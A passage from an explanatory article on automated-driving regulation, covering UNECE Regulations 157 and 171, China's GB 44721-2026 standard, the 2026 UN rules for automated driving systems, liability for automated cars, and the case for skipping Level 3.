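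Under the regulation, the takeover request ends once the driver holds the wheel and looks at the road, whether or not the driver has understood the situation. The machine fallback protects against drivers who don't respond, but much less against drivers who respond badly. Those drivers still have emergency braking, as they would in an ordinary car.

### Supervised driving

A separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), has covered Level 2 cars since September 2024. The driver is always responsible, even when the system initiates a lane change.

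The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the car warns with growing urgency. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop safely. On a motorway, a car that can propose or initiate lane changes must also be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane before stopping, where that is possible and safe.

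A Level 3 car stops by itself when it has reached its limits and nobody has taken over. A Level 2 car also stops by itself, but does so when the driver appears to have stopped watching, even if the road is clear and the automation is working perfectly. If the software makes an error while the driver's eyes are on the road, nothing triggers the stop.

UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess whether the driver is paying attention to the road. It also warns that the better the system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less they will supervise it. Bainbridge made much the same point about industrial plants in 1983.

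The regulation is meant to limit how badly things can go wrong before the driver reacts. The car's actions, including those caused by a failure, must remain controllable for a driver with a realistic reaction time. Manufacturers can achieve this by limiting how strongly the system steers, for example. If the system can't detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for, the manufacturer must document this and explain to the approval authority why it is safe. These requirements still rely on an attentive driver, and the approval authority can't test whether drivers will be attentive.

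### China's mandatory standard

China issued a voluntary standard in 2024. In August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published GB 44721-2026, the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it applies to passenger and goods vehicles, excludes automated parking, and will take effect on 1 July 2027.

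The standard requires the automation to be at least as safe as a qualified driver who is paying attention. 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, reports that a Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over. The standard defines when and how the car must carry out a minimum risk strategy. Inspectors will examine the manufacturer's safety organisation and its evidence file for the product, and independent laboratories will then run confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

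A draft from February was more specific about where the car should stop. According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), it required a Level 3 car whose driver ignored the request to carry out a strategy that could move it out of the way of traffic before stopping. That would be more demanding than UNECE's original rule for slow traffic, which allowed a stop in the lane. Stopping out of the way protects the drivers behind, but it requires the automation to change lanes safely just when it has reached some limit.

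### The UN's global rules

The United Nations has also adopted rules for automated driving in general, not just for lane keeping. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UNECE's vehicle forum approved them as two regulations on 24 June 2026 because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries that don't require this approval, such as the United States. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters.

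The UN rules on automated driving systems take a different approach from Regulation 157, which sets many fixed numbers. Before the vote on the rules, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explained that manufacturers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The case must cover how the system falls back to safety and how it interacts with its users.

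The rules call a person who has to be ready to take over a "fallback user", but they do not require one. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the framework includes vehicles that can operate without a fallback user. The forum also amended about ninety older vehicle regulations, partly to allow for future cars without steering wheels or pedals.

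Late changes to the draft still dealt with both the driver and the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal that referred to a gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task. The proposal also specified a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same figure that Regulation 157 sets as the aim for its minimum risk manoeuvre.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring and motorsport organisations, wants the human role defined more clearly. It argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that a fallback user has to know what the role involves.

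### Who answers for the car while it drives

Technical approval leaves open who pays a fine or compensates a victim. Regulation 157 gives the automation the whole driving task while it is on, but leaves the rules for drivers to national law. It does help investigators establish whether the person or the automation was driving, because the car has to record each time the automation switches on or off and each takeover request. The record includes the reason for the request, such as a planned event or an unavailable driver.

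China's proposed revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to a first reading in August 2026, is unusually direct about who is responsible. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, summarises the relevant articles. If a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving function is active, the manufacturer or importer would have to answer for the violation. A manufacturer that blames something else would have to prove it. The draft would also require manufacturers to train owners to use the function.

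If a car's automated system remains "active" while it waits for the driver to respond, as it does under Regulation 157, the manufacturer would also be responsible for violations during the ten-second wait and the stop that follows. The manufacturer would then have a reason to make both as safe as possible. It could also be tempted to hand over control early, so that the driver is responsible for the violation instead.

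The same guide reports that China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 under which crash victims can claim compensation from the producer or seller if a defect in the vehicle caused the crash. If a defect in a Level 2 car and a mistake by its driver together cause the harm, victims can claim from both the driver and the producer or seller. Courts may order companies to hand over complete driving records, which matters because the manufacturer would otherwise hold most of the evidence.

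### Level 3 on the market

Several carmakers withdrew from Level 3 while regulators were finishing these rules. Stellantis shelved its system in 2025, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW left theirs out of updated models in 2026. The reported reasons were commercial: high cost, weak demand, and systems that worked only in narrow conditions. These withdrawals are therefore not evidence that drivers take over badly.

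The regulations help explain the narrow conditions. Under the original UNECE rules, an owner could use the system only below 60 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions. In practice that meant motorway traffic jams. Going faster requires a car that can change lanes unaided during a minimum risk manoeuvre, which requires sensors with good coverage to the side and rear. This extra hardware probably adds to the cost, but it would also make the system useful on an ordinary motorway trip.

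Other companies are going ahead. General Motors and Ford plan to sell cars from 2028 that let drivers take their eyes off the road. In China, regulators conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, expects Level 3 to reach large-scale use between the second half of 2026 and 2027, though the Chinese standard doesn't apply until mid-2027.

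### Should carmakers skip to Level 4?

One argument for skipping Level 3 is that manufacturers already have to build most of a machine fallback. A Level 3 car must be able to drive for ten seconds after it asks the driver to take over, avoid obstacles in that time and then stop by itself in a minimum risk manoeuvre. The manufacturer also has to pay for cameras that check on the driver, who is still not allowed to sleep. A Level 4 car, which acts as its own fallback, would remove the need for a takeover and the disputes about who was in control when something went wrong.

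A car that can occasionally stop safely is still far from being able to do without a driver. A Level 4 car must reach safety by itself even after the severe failures for which Regulation 157 still allows a handover to the driver. It must also respond sensibly whenever it reaches its limits, and stopping every time would soon become a hazard.

If a million cars each drive on the motorway for an hour a day and reach a limit once every 100 hours, the rate assumed earlier, they would make 10,000 requests a day. If drivers respond as in the log-normal example, about 27 of those would still be unanswered after ten seconds, and those cars would stop. Without drivers, the cars would have to handle all 10,000 cases alone or stop, sometimes in live lanes. The true numbers depend on the request rate and on how many drivers are asleep, but drivers prevent most of the stops even though the car provides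 the last fallback.

A Level 4 car could avoid some stops by leaving at an earlier exit or asking a remote operator for advice, as robotaxis do. The advantage of having a driver also shrinks as the automation improves. If the automation would make only one takeover request every 10,000 hours, a million cars without drivers, each traveling for an hour a day, would face 100 such situations a day in total. An owner serving as the backup would get almost no practice at that rate.
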